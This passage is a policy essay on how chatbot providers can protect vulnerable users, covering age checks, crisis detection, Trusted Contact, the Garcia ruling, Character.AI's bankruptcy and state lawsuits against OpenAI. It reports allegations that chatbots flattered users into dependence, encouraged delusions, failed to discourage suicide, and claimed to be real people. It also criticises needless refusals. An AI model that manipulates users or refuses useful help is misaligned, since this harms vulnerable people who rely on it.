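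Users therefore seem to know what is relevant. Either five facts are too few, or the models made too little use of the facts they had. Giving the models all 14 facts could have helped the researchers tell which explanation was right. The researchers also relied on what people said they would disclose, and in practice people may disclose much less.

Each test consisted of a single question and answer, so the chatbot had no chance to ask anything. A pharmacist asked about a dose will usually ask who the medicine is for, and a chatbot can do the same. One or two well-chosen questions take a few seconds and do not require the provider to build a profile of anyone. Asking them is probably the best first step for advice about medicines or money.

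Asking users about their circumstances will fail when they cannot or will not answer accurately. Someone with a delusion does not describe it as one, and a child who wants to use an adult product can claim to be an adult. Others may be too embarrassed to answer. Most of the vulnerable consumers in the FCA's research had not told any financial firm about their circumstances.

### Checking age

A provider that does not trust users' stated ages can ask for an identity document or estimate age from a photograph or from the way someone writes. Documents are harder to fake than a typed birthday, but the provider then collects sensitive records from all its users to protect some of them, and it shuts out adults who have no documents. Estimating age is less intrusive but less accurate.

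A provider that is unsure of a user's age should choose which version of a chatbot to offer by comparing the harm each mistake would do. Suppose giving a child the adult version does 10 units of harm, and giving an adult the teenage version does 1. The provider should then use the teenage version whenever the chance that the user is a child exceeds 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. If 10% of users are children, a new user is above that threshold before the provider knows anything about them, so everyone should start with the teenage version, and adults should be able to switch by proving their age.

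If the teenage version withholds so much that it does an adult 3 units of harm, for example by refusing to discuss sexual health, the threshold rises to about 23% and new users should start with the adult version instead. A provider that wants to protect children by default therefore has a good reason to make the teenage version as useful as it safely can.

### Watching for signs of crisis

Unlike a user's age, a mental health crisis can begin and end within days, so a provider has to monitor conversations automatically to find users in crisis. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many of ChatGPT's users show signs of distress in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so even tiny percentages meant many people, as *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculated.

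| Sign in a week's conversations | Share of users | Number of people | Answers meeting OpenAI's standard, August 2025 model | The same, October 2025 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

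(Some people show more than one sign, so the rows overlap.)

The last two columns come from tests on conversations that OpenAI chose because they were difficult, so the 9% is not the share of people at risk of suicide who got a bad answer. OpenAI also wrote the standard, trained the model to meet it and graded the results with its own software. As a partial check, outside clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found that the newer model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than the older GPT-4o. But the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, and neither OpenAI's tests nor the clinicians' review measured whether users were better off afterwards.

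In August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), the non-profit Common Sense Media tested the chatbot and rated it an "unacceptable risk" in October because it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a helpline or a professional.

Detecting rare events also produces many false alarms. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations, but it publishes no error rates for its detector. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the 1.2 million people with explicit signs of suicidal intent and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would correctly flag about 1.1 million people a week and wrongly flag 8 million, so only about 12% of its flags would be correct. If a trained person spent ten minutes on each flag,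 the company would need about 43,000 full-time reviewers.

Like a child protection agency, a provider can require different amounts of evidence for different actions. Showing a helpline number to someone who does not need it does almost no harm, so the software can do this on weak evidence. It can also pass the conversation to a model that handles such subjects better, as OpenAI does. Telling a relative that someone may be suicidal reveals something very private, so it requires much stronger evidence and a human check.

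OpenAI follows this approach in a feature called Trusted Contact. An adult user names another adult, who must accept the invitation within a week, according to IT Brief UK. If the software detects a serious risk of suicide, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to get in touch first. Trained staff then review the case, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour, and the contact is alerted only if they approve.

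OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describes an optional feature for alerting someone the user has named, and warns that it is not an emergency service. Staff review alerts before they are sent, which protects the user's privacy from a mistaken alert, but the review does not cover the chatbot's answers, which the user has already read. The feature also does nothing for people who never set it up, probably including many of the loneliest users, who may have nobody to name.

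### The case against personalised protection

A provider could go further and adjust its protection to everything it can infer about each user. Goanta's *Personalized Consumer Vulnerability* gives four reasons to be wary of building this idea into European consumer law. First, if the law treats everyone online as vulnerable in some situation, the term no longer distinguishes anyone, and children or people with addictions may lose the special protection they have as groups. Second, businesses and consumers cannot predict what the law requires if it varies from person to person. Third, profiling is too inaccurate to justify legal consequences for an individual. Fourth, a focus on the design of platforms can distract from the people who use them to lie and defraud.

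The third argument is the most serious for chatbots. Software that screens for confusion may misclassify someone writing in a second language and give her simpler, less useful answers. Users may never learn that the software has categorised them, so they cannot correct it. Inferring vulnerability also requires the provider to analyse, and probably to store, the most intimate things people type.

Goanta's last argument applies less well to companion chatbots, which providers design to act as a friend or partner. Users' emotional attachment is to the product itself, so oversight should focus on the product's design.

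The method of *Safe for Whom?* offers a practical answer to the objection about legal certainty. A regulator could publish a fixed set of vulnerable user profiles and require providers to report how safe their chatbots' answers would be for each. Providers would then know what they had to do, without having to find out which of their real users matched a profile. Human experts would need to check at least a sample of the scores.

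### Protecting everyone by default

The alternative to identifying vulnerable users is to give everyone the same strong protection. Let *p* be the share of users who need a safeguard, *b* its benefit to each of them and *h* its harm to each of the others. Applying the safeguard to everyone is worthwhile if *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *h*. For a danger that affects 0.15% of users, the harm to each of the others must be less than about 1/666 of the benefit to each affected user. Very few safeguards meet that condition, and refusing to discuss medicines or depression with anyone does not.

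A provider can raise *p* without profiling anyone by choosing precautions according to the subject of the conversation. If one in ten people who raise a subject is in danger, a precaution can be justified as long as its burden on each of the other nine is no more than one-ninth of its benefit to the one. A chatbot can always ask for the child's weight when answering questions about children's medicines, and always mention keeping enough for rent when answering questions about paying off debt. Like the Post Office's fences, these additions protect people at risk without anyone having to identify them.

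Refusals have much greater drawbacks than some other safeguards. A nurse asking about a dangerous combination of drugs may need the answer urgently, and a person who has lived with depression for years may find a list of helpline numbers insulting. Refusals often do the most harm to adults who are themselves vulnerable because they have no doctor or adviser to ask. A provider that reports how often its chatbot gives harmful answers should therefore also report how often the chatbot needlessly refuses to give useful ones, with separate figures for each group of users.

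### The *Garcia* ruling

Courts have only begun to consider what chatbot providers owe their users. On Character.AI, an app made by Character Technologies, people chat with AI versions of fictional characters and celebrities. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had used the app heavily, died by suicide. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims continue (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, 2025). At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the app had caused the death.

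The company argued that it owed the boy no duty of care because it had no special relationship with him. In Florida, a duty to prevent someone's suicide usually depends on having custody of the person, as a hospital does, and Conway found no legal authority for extending that to control over an app. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and is in a position to control it. Conway held that the company owed this duty because it had released the app to the public. This duty does not depend on the user's age, and a provider with millions of users can foresee almost every kind of vulnerability.

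Conway also treated the app as a product, but only for claims about defects in the app, not claims about ideas expressed in it. The alleged defects included the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems, and characters that imitated human mannerisms. The company had also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

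The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the doubt about whether chatbot output is speech clearly wrong, since speech consists of stringing words together. He also considers the distinction between an app's defects and its content illusory. The second criticism has some force, because a character's insistence that it is a real person could count as either a defect or content. The distinction is still useful in practice because it directs claims towards features that a company can fix once for all its users. Adding an age check or a reporting button is far easier than having people read every message.

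Goldman adds that a lack of age checks cannot be a defect, because the government cannot constitutionally require them online. The constitutional claim is now too broad, because in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites (*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*). The court did not decide whether a state may require them for chatbots.

### Settlement and bankruptcy

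The Florida court never ruled on the facts. The parties told it in January 2026 that they had agreed in principle to settle, and Garcia's side ended the case for good on 15 October. The terms are not on the public docket. Moen (2026) reports in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a summary of court records on an app maker's website, that three other families' suits against the company ended the same way that month. As of 25 October, Moen had found no court ruling holding a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

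Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. It owed more than $50 million and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company wants to sell its assets free of existing claims, as far as the law allows (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). If the bankruptcy court agrees, people the app has already harmed may find it hard to claim against the buyer. The threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent for a company that has little money and can sell its product this way.

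The company announced the winning bids on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition would pay more than $32 million for the app, its brand and its models, and keep the app running. Disney would pay $20 million for assets that include a licence to some of the technology. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

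The buyer would also get adult users' accounts and chat histories. Attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions for handling users' data. In November, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the company's standard sale contract contained none of them. The deal announced in December excludes the accounts and data of users under 18, which protects the children whom the company has identified. The buyer may still get the records of children who gave a false age and of adults who confided in a character when they were ill.

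### The states' cases against OpenAI

State governments have since sued OpenAI, the largest provider. Florida was the first, on 1 June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). Eight more states sued on 14 October, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Texas has also sued, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

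The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints describe ChatGPT giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging delusions, and assisting with or failing to discourage suicide and violence. The states also allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter users and make them dependent on it, and that the company collected children's data without proper consent or adequate steps to identify which users were children. OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits, including four that individuals filed in San Francisco on the same day.

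In a public statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it has age-specific protections many competitors lack, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. It also said that no system can be perfect and that it wanted rules for the whole industry rather than for one company.

The fact that no system is perfect does not settle whether OpenAI took reasonable care or described its product accurately. The request for rules that cover all chatbot companies is more persuasive, because a teenager who dislikes one chatbot's safeguards can switch to another within minutes. The states' main claim, which concerns false promises, is limited as a way to protect vulnerable people because a company can reduce its risk of facing such a claim by promising less, without making its chatbot any safer.

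### Companion-chatbot laws and a duty of care

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. An operator must have a protocol to keep its chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. These duties apply to all users. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that the chatbot is an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York has a similar but shorter law.

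SB 243 gives operators extra duties only toward users they know are minors, which weakens the protection for children. A company that never checks ages will know of few minors and owe the extra duties to few of them. Changing "knows" to "knows or ought to know", as in negligence law, would remove the incentive not to check. From July 2027, SB 243 also requires operators to report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year, but that count will not include people in crisis whom the software missed.

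No federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children or guard against it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to impose a duty of care. Companies would have to design and run their chatbots with precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, test the chatbots' safety for minors, and publish the results. The group argues that companies can quietly abandon voluntary commitments, and that even if the large firms keep theirs, teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards. The GUARD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would instead ban companion chatbots for minors and require age checks for all users.

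A duty of care seems better than a ban, since it lets a provider keep what is useful to teenagers and fix what is dangerous. Its weakness is that "reasonable" care is vague. A cautious company might make its chatbot refuse to discuss anything sensitive with a young person, including the abuse or depression that made her turn to it. Published tests would help only if they measured such refusals as well as harmful answers.

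Most of the people in OpenAI's figures who show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal intent are probably adults, so a duty limited to minors would also leave most of them out. Congress could extend the duty to cover foreseeable harm to any user and reserve the stricter measures, such as parental controls, for children. Adults could then keep using chatbots without proving who they are, and providers would still have to show how their chatbots' answers would affect someone who was ill, in debt or alone.
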